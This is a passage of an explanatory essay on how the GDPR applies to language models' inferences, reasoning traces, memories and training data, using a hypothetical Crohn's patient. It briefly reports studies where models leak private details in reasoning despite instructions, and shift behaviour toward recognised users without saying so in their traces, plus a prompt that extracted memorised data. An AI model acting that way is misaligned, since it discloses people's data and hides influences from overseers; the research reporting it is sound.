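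Models also make inferences that contradict what users have told them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three models. In some, the user stated their gender, race, age or social status and then brought up hobbies, food or drinks stereotypically linked to another group. For instance, a man might ask about clothing design. All three models tended to represent some users as having a different gender from the one they had stated. Shifting the models' activations toward the stated identity largely corrected this.

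A similar mistake occurred during the development of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic investigated this with a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user's first language was really Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers later traced the problem to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

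The same tool's descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them. Some details are made up, so the researchers recommend trusting recurring themes more than individual claims. If a company ran the tool on Anna's chat, a description that named the wrong bowel disease might still correctly indicate that the model was treating her as a patient.

### Is an activation profiling?

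Calculating a reply to Anna counts as processing her data, even if the model infers nothing about her. Profiling is a narrower category, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as their health, interests or economic situation.

The GDPR does not forbid profiling in general, but it gives people some extra protection against it. For example, a person can stop any profiling for direct marketing simply by objecting to it.

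There is a good argument that the activations in Anna's conversation involve profiling. The definition sets no minimum duration and does not require anyone to store or read the result. If the model treats her as a Crohn's patient and picks recipes accordingly, it has used her questions to predict something about her health. The editing experiments by Holmov and colleagues support this by showing that information about a user in the activations can change what a model writes.

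The argument against calling this profiling relies on the word "evaluate". In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that the word suggests some form of assessment or judgement about a person, and that simply sorting people by known characteristics is not always profiling, depending on the purpose. The company's purpose was to answer a question about food. Any useful reply must consider what the user seems to need, so if that counted as profiling, nearly every chatbot reply would involve it.

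The argument that this counts as profiling is strongest if the company designed the chatbot to adapt to users' traits, or if changing the illness the model inferred would change its answer. The argument is weak if the only evidence is a successful probe, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Either way, the company needs a justification for using Anna's questions.

By contrast, if the company runs the probe and stores "73% likely to be chronically ill" next to Anna's account, it has deliberately evaluated her health and created a new record about her. Auditors who use probes would face the same problem, which a later section covers.

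### What a model writes down before it answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, may be hidden from the user or shown only as a summary, and the company may keep it in its logs. In Anna's case, the trace might contain the sentence "The user probably has Crohn's disease, so I should avoid high-fiber suggestions", while the answer mentions no illness.

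Sensitive information often appears in a model's reasoning trace when it is missing from the answer. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to replace private details with placeholders while reasoning still used at least one real detail between 19% and 78% of the time. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the protected information was confidential records about other people. These details appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model and setting. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

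Reasoning can make a model's answers less likely to leak personal data while increasing the total amount of personal data it writes. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected information fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies contained a leak in either the reasoning or the answer. Reasoning traces can contain new conclusions as well as copied details. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested models that gather fragments of information from several tools, and found sensitive conclusions in some traces whose final answers did not reveal them.

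Under the *Nowak* and pharmacy rulings, a sentence in a trace saying that Anna "probably" has Crohn's can still be personal data, even though it is only an assessment. A company could argue that the trace is only a draft, because the model may generate the possibility that Anna has Crohn's, then the possibility that she is asking for her brother, without settling on either. The company might compare the trace to the case officer's legal analysis in *YS*, but Anna could check whether the sentence about Crohn's is accurate.

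The trace is therefore very likely Anna's personal data, and the sentence about her illness is much easier to describe as profiling than a pattern of activations would be. If the company keeps the trace, she can ask for a copy, although the company might withhold parts that would reveal trade secrets. If the company deletes the trace as soon as it has sent the answer, there is nothing left to copy, but the company still needed a justification for producing the trace. It could argue that the trace was necessary for a good answer. *Leaky Thoughts* found that anonymizing the reasoning made models significantly less useful, which gives this argument some support. The company would need a separate reason to keep the trace for months.

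A trace is also an unreliable record of what influenced the answer. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, told models that they were talking to one of 280 people, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and invented members of the public. With some of the researchers, Claude became less confident in predictions about its own behavior and less suspicious of borderline requests. With one Anthropic researcher, its stated confidence fell by 5 percentage points. In a comparison of 24 models, the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned recognizing the user in fewer than 3% of their traces, although their answers still shifted.

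Recognizing someone this way combines an email address that the software supplied with facts that the model had memorized about the address's owner. Most users are not famous enough for this to work. But if a model had memorized Anna's forum post along with her name, an account in her real name might be enough to bring her diagnosis into a conversation about something else.

### Saved memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about users. GPT-4o, applying the GDPR's definitions, classed 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data. It found special category data in at least one note for 54% of participants, and health was the most common subject.

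The 28% is probably far below the share of notes that would legally count as personal data. Even a note such as "prefers short answers" is personal data whenever the company can link the account to a person, because it describes the account holder. The figure for sensitive notes may also be too low, because the Court interprets sensitive data broadly to include data that reveal a trait indirectly.

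A stored note about Anna's illness is clearly her personal data, and the company remains the controller even if she can view and delete it. Whether the note involves profiling is less clear. If Anna writes "remember that I have Crohn's disease", saving the sentence is only storage. If the model concludes from her questions that she has Crohn's and saves that conclusion, the company has evaluated her health. The company also evaluates her if it later uses the note to predict what she will buy.

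The difference also affects consent. If Anna asked for her diagnosis to be remembered, that is some evidence that she agreed to its storage, though explicit consent to process health data also requires that she understood what the company would do with it. An automatic note is not evidence that she agreed. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a way to distinguish requested memories from automatic ones in exported chat logs. The method compares the message just before each new memory with known commands to remember something, and classifies the memory as requested if they are at least 80% similar and as automatic otherwise. It could misclassify an unusually worded request, but a company could use a similar check to find sensitive notes that nobody asked for.

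### When an inference decides something

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule for decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on explicit consent. Decisions based on special category data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and they require suitable safeguards.

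The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely produced a number and that the lender made the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would usually not know how the score was calculated and the company that calculated it would not have to explain it.

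Suppose the company behind Anna's chatbot sold travel insurers a score for how likely each user was to need medical treatment abroad, and one insurer turned away almost everyone with a high score. Under this ruling, the chatbot company would probably be making the decision, even though it never handled Anna's application. Because the score comes from health data, calling it necessary for the insurance contract would not be enough to justify it.

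Most of what a chatbot infers has no such consequences. If it recommends low-fiber recipes because it infers that Anna is ill, the effect is too small for Article 22. The salary advice that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied is a harder case, because following a recommendation $20,000 too low could cost someone a great deal. But Article 22 probably does not cover this advice, because the user decides what salary to ask for, while the ruling concerned a business relying on a score to decide about somebody else.

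Article 22 would cover an employer that lets an AI assistant decide who gets posted abroad. Suppose Anna asks the assistant how to take refrigerated injections on a plane, and it later rejects her application for a posting. A manager's sign-off might not exempt the decision if the manager almost always accepts the assistant's recommendation. The employer also couldn't rely on the fact that the assistant never wrote anything about an illness, because Article 22 applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve an explicit inference.

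The stricter rule for sensitive data does depend on what the decision was based on. A probe could find Anna's illness in the activations even if the assistant had rejected her for lack of experience. A more direct test would be to rerun the application many times with and without her question about injections and compare the rejection rates. If the question made rejection more likely, the regulator would not need to prove that the model had inferred Crohn's disease, because the question itself is probably health data.

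Anna could also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. The assistant's reasoning trace would be easier to read, but a trace can leave out something that changed the result, as Zhong and colleagues found with recognized users.

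## Training on records of people's behavior

After a chatbot has answered Anna's questions about flare-ups and injections, the company that runs it may keep the conversation and use it to train its next model. Behavioral data are records of what people do, including chats like hers, messages, clicks and purchases. The company has to justify this training even if nobody could ever recover her words from the new model, because using personal data for training is itself processing.

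### How behavioral data differ from published text

Anna wrote her forum post for other patients and could leave out anything she did not want them to know. Many people are less guarded with a chatbot, and their purchase records can include things they would leave out of a post.

Records that cover months or years also reveal habits. Suppose that a supermarket's app shows five changes in what Anna buys, such as giving up nuts and stocking up on rehydration salts, and that each change is four times as common among people with Crohn's disease as among people without it. One change alone would raise the probability that she has the disease from 0.3% to about 1.3%. But if the five changes are otherwise unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the odds become

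(1 ÷ 299) × 4⁵ ≈ 3.4

or a probability of about 77%. Real habits overlap, since someone who gives up nuts probably gives up seeds too, so the true figure would be lower.

Behavioral data also contain information about people other than the user. Anna's messages include her brother's replies, and she might tell a chatbot that her manager has started drinking again. The manager may have no account with the company, probably receives no notice, and cannot change Anna's settings to turn off training.

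### What developers use the records for

Chat logs show developers what people ask for and where a model fails them. Some chatbots also show two answers and let the user pick one. The developer can use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, commonly with the formula

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the function that probes use to turn a sum into a probability. If A scores 1, B scores 2 and Anna picks A, the scoring model gave her choice a probability of only 27%. Training then raises A's score slightly and lowers B's. The developer goes on to train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Anna's click makes almost no difference by itself, and the chatbot mostly learns what users in general prefer.

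Other models predict what people will do. A recommender system uses someone's past clicks to predict the next one. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, was built to predict human choices much more broadly. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, and the model predicts each choice from the earlier ones. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialized psychological models did.

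Centaur's training data came from people who took part in experiments. A company could train a similar model on the purchases or chats of people who never agreed to be in a study of how they make decisions. In either case, the weights would mostly contain learned associations about people in general. If someone entered Anna's last fifty purchases and asked for the next one, the model would infer something about her at run time.

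### Meta's public posts and the Cologne court

Companies that train on behavioral data often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. In 2024, Meta announced that it would use this basis to train on what its European users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, but it postponed the plan by about a year. In the meantime, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025), it worked with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and other authorities, developed users' right to object and added technical measures to remove identifying details. A German consumer association then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on May 23, 2025, four days before Meta planned to start.

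heise's *Urgent decision* reports how the court applied the three conditions. It considered AI training a legitimate purpose. It found the processing necessary because training requires large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymize completely, and because no less intrusive method would work equally well. In the balancing, it gave weight to the fact that Meta had informed users the year before and that they could object.

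Legitimate interest does not lift the separate prohibition on processing special category data. According to heise's *Cologne ruling*, the court held that users who post sensitive information about themselves on a public account have manifestly made it public, because the average user must know that anyone can see it and that search engines may find it.

This reasoning does not work for sensitive information about someone else. If Anna's sister writes publicly about Anna's illness, Anna has not published anything. The court assumed, with some doubt, that the prohibition would apply only once Anna asked Meta to remove the information. It also considered people who cannot object to training on posts about them. *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court judged the interference with their rights fairly minor, given Meta's safeguards,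 and thought specific harm unlikely. This is the weakest part of the decision, because Anna can't ask Meta to remove a post she doesn't know exists.

The ruling came in urgent proceedings, after only a preliminary examination, and the parties can still bring a full case. Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), but heise reports that he considered training legally possible for posts published after mid-2024. This distinction makes sense because the balancing depends on what people could reasonably expect, and someone who posted in 2012, unlike someone who posted in 2025, could not have known about Meta's plan.

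In a cease-and-desist letter sent to Meta nine days before the ruling, the privacy group noyb argued that Meta should have asked for consent, that data from even a tenth of its users would be enough to learn European languages, and that competitors had built better models without any social media data. These are good objections to the claim that Meta needed everyone's posts, although a model trained only on volunteers' data might be worse at representing people who rarely volunteer.

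Critics can also point to a 2023 judgment against Meta, which the EDPB cites in its opinion on AI models. The Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, because Meta's processing was extensive, affected users significantly, and went beyond what they could reasonably expect. That case concerned data that Meta had collected and combined from many services and websites, which is more intrusive than using public posts, so the Cologne court was not bound to reach the same result.

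Regulators outside the EU have ended up with similar compromises. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It objected to Meta's use of legitimate interest, to how hard it was to opt out, and to the use of children's data. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out minors' data for the time being. In Britain, Meta paused its plans at the regulator's request and resumed them in September 2024 with a simpler way to object. The regulator stressed that it had not approved the training.

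### Posts that outsiders scrape

Meta already had a relationship with its users, unlike an outside developer that scrapes their posts. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, adopted in July 2026, address scraping by outside developers. They exclude a company's use of its own data, such as Meta's use of Facebook posts or a chatbot company's use of its chat logs.

Under the draft, whether people can reasonably expect developers to copy their posts depends largely on the site. They can if the platform is open to all, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, but not if it blocks scrapers and says that it does not allow AI training. The EDPB suggests that developers leave out posts visible only after logging in. It also warns that large-scale scraping may lead people to censor themselves, partly because someone could use a model to identify anonymous writers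 or to profile them.

Two of the EDPB's examples show how much safeguards can affect whether a developer may rely on legitimate interest. In the first, a developer collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without any added protection, and cannot rely on it. In the second, the developer of a text generator will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, excludes copyrighted content, limits memorization, restricts harmful output, lists its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights.

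The developer also has to tell people what it is doing. The EDPB accepts a public notice for forum posts that go back 20 years and contain no direct identifiers. But if a developer scrapes recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, it should inform each of them.

For sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, the EDPB draws on a 2019 ruling on search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and only after someone asks it to check a result. The Cologne court took a very similar view, that a request activates the prohibition. But the EDPB would require a developer to act without waiting for a request. The developer would have to filter data before collecting them, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies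 them, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and keep monitoring the model's output.

*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law blog Privacy World, objects that the EDPB's requirements don't always account for limits the EDPB itself admits. Developers may not know what they have collected, and they can't easily make a model unlearn it. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't delete a diagnosis that it hasn't recognized as one. The EDPB might reply that filtering out most sensitive data is still better than filtering out none. The EDPB consulted on the draft until October 30, so the final version may differ.

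### Chat logs

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats with Claude unless they opted out. A company that relies on legitimate interest for such training easily meets the first condition, because improving a conversational assistant is a legitimate interest.

Necessity is harder to show. A company can find problems in real chats that it would miss in invented ones, but if it already deals with its users, it can ask them for permission. The EDPB notes that the availability of less intrusive options may depend on whether such a relationship exists. It refers to a 2024 case in which the Court of Justice pointed out that the Dutch tennis association could have asked its members before passing their data to sponsors for marketing. A chatbot company might argue that too few users would agree, or that those who agreed would not be typical.

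For the balancing, the EDPB suggests asking whether the company uses people's data only to tailor the service to them or also to improve the model for everyone. Anna might expect a chatbot to use her earlier questions when it plans her next trip. It is less clear that she expects the company to use them to train the model her employer will use next year, and a sentence in the privacy policy does not by itself make that reasonable to expect. The EDPB lists measures that can help the company's case, including giving people an unconditional right to opt out before training begins, waiting between collecting the data and using them, and replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones.

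None of these measures provides an exception for health data, so the company has to keep Anna's questions about Crohn's out of the training data or get her explicit consent. Leaving a training setting switched on does not count as explicit consent. If the company cannot separate the sensitive chats from the rest, the Court's ruling on mixed datasets could bring the whole collection under the prohibition. Training on chat logs by default is therefore much harder to defend legally than training on public posts.

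### Private messages

AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, can connect to an email or messaging account. On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several companies had planned to train models on data that such tools extract from private messages. The companies committed not to do so after talks with the DPC. The DPC called such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

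The DPC's concern about non-users shows why private messages fail the balancing test more clearly than chat logs do. Suppose Anna's brother emails her about his divorce, and she later lets an agent sort her inbox. He wrote to one person, probably doesn't know about the agent, and has no practical chance to object. Anna can consent to the use of her own data but not his. The developer has no greater interest in using these messages than in using chat logs, and it has many other sources of text.

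The statement is a regulator's position, which a court could still reject, and it leaves some cases open. For example, if Anna copies her brother's email into a chatbot to ask for advice, his words enter an ordinary chat log with no connection to her inbox. The DPC also told the companies that they may train on sensitive data, but only in full compliance with the GDPR. Several companies have agreed not to use such data, and the DPC's talks with the companies continue.

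### Supervision without many rulings

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the world's largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its September 2026 report covers around 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and most of the DPC's contacts with them ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). In May 2026, Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with companies. Generative AI accounted for 79% of those AI dealings, or about a fifth of the total.

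The Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. Companies present their plans before launch, and the DPC tries to get them changed. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, notes that 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters might evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC believes that explaining afterwards cannot replace the duty to inform people beforehand.

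This process led LinkedIn to change its plan to train on its members' data. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn cut back the types of data and the period they covered, improved its notices and its protection of minors, and added filters for potentially sensitive material, such as posts in trade union groups. It also had to report, within five months of starting, on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC then decided that it did not need to intervene further for now, but said that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training.

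When a company does not cooperate, the DPC can go to court. It first did so in 2024, to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. But companies have mostly accepted its recommendations, according to an official quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. Recommendations let the DPC intervene quickly, and LinkedIn's members got better protection before training began. However, they don't settle what the law means. LinkedIn still has no formal decision that its training is lawful, so its members have no decision to challenge. The EU's proposed Article 88c, which the next section covers, would add a rule on legitimate interest for AI to the GDPR.

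### Too strict or too lenient

In an October 2026 paper, the law professor Douwe Korff warns against using personal and supposedly anonymized data to train AI. According to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary by Lawgent, the Swedish firm that commissioned the paper, he argues that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions. He objects that the EU's AI Act allows exceptions to purpose limitation and to the rules on sensitive data where people most need those protections. He also sees no justification for the Act's exemptions for research and pre-market testing. These exemptions matter because a developer may have trained and tested a model extensively before anyone can buy it. His point about automated decisions concerns how companies use a model, so it is not in itself an argument against training one.

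Industry's main complaint is that data protection law delays releases. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organization GovAI, which Markeviciute (2026) reported on in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. The researchers compared the release dates of 375 models and related products from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, and data protection seemed to be the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data.

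The study gives the complaint some support, but it relied on public sources for the reasons for delays, and companies may prefer to blame regulation when a product isn't ready. It found no delays of publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It also found fewer delays in Britain, whose data protection law is similar to the EU's. The researchers think the difference probably comes from stricter enforcement in the EU and regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies. Clearer guidance might therefore prevent many delays without weakening data protection.

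Small companies may also have to change their products. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, largely because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% said they had not. The survey did not separate data protection from other AI rules, and removing a feature may be what lawmakers intended.

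### What a model can learn without the barred data

Rules on training data can limit what a model memorizes. If a developer never trains on private messages, the email from Anna's brother will not end up in the weights unless the text also appears somewhere else. The rules have much less influence on learned associations, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a model learns from a million users that 30% of those who mention a flare-up also ask about travel. The typical sampling error of that figure is

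√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00046

or 0.046 percentage points. If a tenth of the users opt out, the error rises to 0.048 percentage points. The model would learn practically the same pattern, as long as the people who opted out resemble the rest. The result could be different for a rare disease if nearly all of the patients objected.

Removing a sensitive trait from the data is not enough either, because the remaining data may reveal it. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. When their statistical model compared a gay man with a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 88% of the time from likes alone. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages explicitly connected with being gay, so deleting those likes would have left most of the clues in place.

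The researchers did need to know some volunteers' sexual orientation to learn which likes went with it. A developer that removed every statement about an identifiable person's orientation from its training data would block that method. However, a language model can learn many of the same connections from novels, news and research papers that discuss the trait without referring to identifiable people. A recommender system might not need even those, because it can learn that certain people make similar choices without a label for what they have in common.

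The DPC's December statement also concerns only training. An agent that isn't allowed to learn from Anna's inbox can still read it when she asks for help, and may infer from her brother's email that he is depressed. Similarly, LinkedIn's filters can keep posts from trade union groups out of its training data, but a model that has learned about strikes and collective agreements from the news could still guess which members belong to a union.

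## The proposed EU rule on sensitive data kept in a model

Filters such as LinkedIn's miss some sensitive posts, and under current EU law those posts can make the whole training set illegal. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would add an exception that in some cases lets a developer leave such data in a model's weights, provided that the data are not disclosed.

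### One sensitive item

The problem comes from *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta, then called Facebook, to stop linking people's Facebook accounts to data about what they did elsewhere unless they agreed. The data came from Instagram, WhatsApp, and outside websites that used Facebook tools such as the "Like" button. Meta challenged the order in a German court. One question that court referred to the Court of Justice was whether Meta processes special category data when it records a visit to a gay dating site or a political party's website.

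In July 2023 the Court held that data about a website visit counts as sensitive if the visit can reveal a sensitive trait, whether or not the information is correct or Meta was looking for it. The Court also held that if a company cannot separate mixed data during collection, one sensitive item without an exception brings the whole set under the prohibition. The EDPB recalls this rule in its opinion.

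A web scrape can hardly avoid this. Suppose that only one page in a million contains a sensitive detail about an identifiable person, which is surely too low. The chance that ten million pages contain no such detail is

0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000, and training sets for large language models are far bigger than that. Filtering reduces the number of sensitive pages without bringing it to zero. If a billion pages include ten million sensitive ones, a filter that catches 99.9% of them leaves 10,000.

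The developer would then need an exception for every item that remains. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public, but nobody can check whether it applies to 10,000 pages that the filter missed. The European Law Institute's response (Wendehorst et al.) acknowledges the difficulty of finding a legal basis for each individual data point and warns that the Court's recent case law on sensitive data could lead to the "paralysation of the European digital economy".

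A court might still read the judgment more narrowly, because Meta was tracking identifiable users across the web, which a scraper usually doesn't do. The Cologne court and the EDPB have both accepted that some AI training can be lawful, though on different conditions. A developer that relies on either view takes a legal risk with its entire training set.

### What the Commission proposed

A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an eleventh exception to the prohibition on processing special category data, covering the development and operation of AI systems and models. The Meta judgment applies only where there is no exception, so one stray diagnosis would no longer make the whole dataset illegal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, explains in a note that the exception is for controllers that do not aim to process sensitive data but end up processing some. A company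 that trains a diagnostic model on patient files could not use the exception.

Article 9(5) sets the conditions:

- The developer must take appropriate technical and organizational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data.
- If it nevertheless identifies such data in its training, testing or validation datasets, or in the system or model itself, it must remove them.
- If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must effectively protect the data, without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

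The EDPB's draft on web scraping shows what the measures to avoid collection might look like. Besides filtering, a developer could define precise collection criteria, list the data it expects to find, and replace some of the real data with synthetic data.

The duty to remove applies to data the developer has identified. This gives companies a reason not to test their models for memorized diagnoses, because a company that never tests will not find any to remove. A regulator could argue that measures without any testing are not "appropriate", but requiring the tests by law would be safer.

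Whether removal takes disproportionate effort will depend heavily on where the data are. A developer can usually delete a known post from a dataset by searching for it and erasing the copies. Removing it from the weights may require retraining or techniques that work only partly, which the next section examines. The Commission's preamble mentions the case where removing memorized data would require re-engineering the model. The larger and more expensive the model, the easier it is to argue that removal is disproportionate, although larger models also tend to memorize more.

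### Holding and disclosing

Current law makes no general distinction between storing sensitive data and disclosing them. Both are illegal unless an exception applies, though disclosure makes the harm worse and the fine larger.

Under the proposal, if a developer has shown that removing sensitive data, such as a diagnosis, from a model would take disproportionate effort, the data may stay in the weights, but the developer must prevent its disclosure. The proposal therefore treats a model's contents as covered by the law, but permits them under these conditions.

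The proposed exception also weighs against Hamburg's position in its dispute with the EDPB, because nobody would need an exception for sensitive data "in" a model if no language model contained personal data. Hamburg could reply that the provision also covers AI systems, which may include an ordinary database alongside the model. But the Commission named the model separately, and the proposal's preamble refers to data that a model has memorized. A court applying this article would find it hard to hold that weights can never contain personal data, though it would still need something like the EDPB's test to decide which weights do.

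There is a reasonable case for treating holding data differently from disclosing it. Most of what could happen to Anna because a model contains her diagnosis would happen only if someone extracted it, and retraining a model to delete one sentence could cost millions. But the protection has to last as long as the data do. Someone may steal the weights or find a prompt that gets past the filter, as Nasr and colleagues found one in 2023 that got past ChatGPT's conversational habits. A filter that stops 99.99% of attempts lets through 100 in every million.

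The wording of the duty to protect also matters, because keeping data from being "used to produce" an answer is harder than keeping them out of its text. Suppose a model has memorized Anna's post, recognizes her name from her account and suggests low-fiber recipes without mentioning an illness. A filter that searches the answer for her diagnosis would find nothing, even though the model had used it.

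An intermediate draft by Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, went further. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a developer that could not reasonably erase the data would have to protect them "against any further processing". Taken literally, this is impossible for data in the weights, because storing them there is itself processing. If every prompt also processes the data encoded in a model's parameters, as Germany's federal commissioner suspects it may, the developer could not run the model. The drafters presumably meant to rule out only deliberate uses of the data.

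The duty to protect is much harder for developers of open-weight models to meet. If someone can extract Anna's diagnosis from the weights, publishing them makes the diagnosis available to everyone who downloads them, and those people can switch off any accompanying filter. The developer would have to remove the data before release or not release the model. The exception is therefore much more useful to companies that do not release their weights.

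### Anna's post under the proposal

Suppose a developer excluded patients' forums from its scrape, but a general question-and-answer site had copied Anna's post with her name. Other pages had quoted the post dozens of times, and the model memorized it. Current law probably forbids the developer to keep her diagnosis in the weights.

Under the Commission's proposal, leaving out the patients' forums would count in the developer's favor. If a tester later recovered the post from the model, the developer would have to delete every copy it could find in its datasets, since that takes little effort. It could argue that retraining the model for this one post would be disproportionate, and block the diagnosis from outputs instead. The diagnosis would stay in that model's weights until the company retired it. A successor trained from scratch on the cleaned dataset should not contain the post, unless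 the search had missed a paraphrase.

The exception would not apply if the developer had deliberately collected posts from patients' forums to improve its model's medical answers, because it would have made no effort to avoid sensitive data.

Anna could still ask for erasure, because the exception lifts the prohibition on processing health data but leaves her other rights in place. A developer could meet every condition in Article 9(5) and still have to erase her data if she successfully objected. The European Law Institute would address this by easing certain obligations and rights when immediate compliance would take disproportionate effort. This would make the law more consistent, but it would weaken the one right that might have forced the developer to change the weights.

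Agence Europe reports, however, that the Cypriot draft excluded data collected through prompts, such as Anna's conversations with a chatbot, from the exception for developing AI. If that limit survives, a company that trained on her questions about flare-ups could not treat the data about her illness as an accidental leftover. The limit makes sense because a company that runs a general chatbot knows that people will ask it about their health.

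The proposal would have little effect on what a model can infer. General associations are not data about Anna, so the developer would have nothing to remove.

### Legitimate interest for AI

A developer also needs a legal basis, so the Commission proposed Article 88c, which would let a company rely on legitimate interest when processing is necessary to develop or operate AI. The company could not rely on it where another law requires consent or where the person's interests outweigh the company's, in particular if the person is a child. The company would have to minimize data when choosing its sources, guard against disclosure of data the model retains, inform people better and give them an unconditional right to object.

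Much of the proposal repeats what developers can already do. In their Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted in February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor pointed out that developers can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in suitable cases, and they saw no need for a special article. The European Law Institute wanted a special article, but one that wasn't limited to AI as the EU's AI Act defines it. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, includes a similar objection from Latvia to the exception for sensitive data. The GDPR is supposed to be neutral between technologies, and a search index can accidentally include a person's diagnosis just as a language model can.

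The Council's version, now numbered Article 88bis, keeps the basic idea. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI, but would still have to weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply whatever legal basis the company used.

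That is broader than the Commission's text because the right to object would also cover companies that rely on another legal basis, such as a contract. But it is weaker because under Article 21 a person normally has to give reasons connected with their own situation, which the company can dispute. The Commission's text would have given Anna an unconditional right to object.

### The abandoned change to the definition

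The Commission also wanted to change what counts as personal data. Under its proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if someone else could identify them. This follows from the Court's ruling on the Single Resolution Board and Deloitte. The Commission added that the information would not become personal data for that company merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

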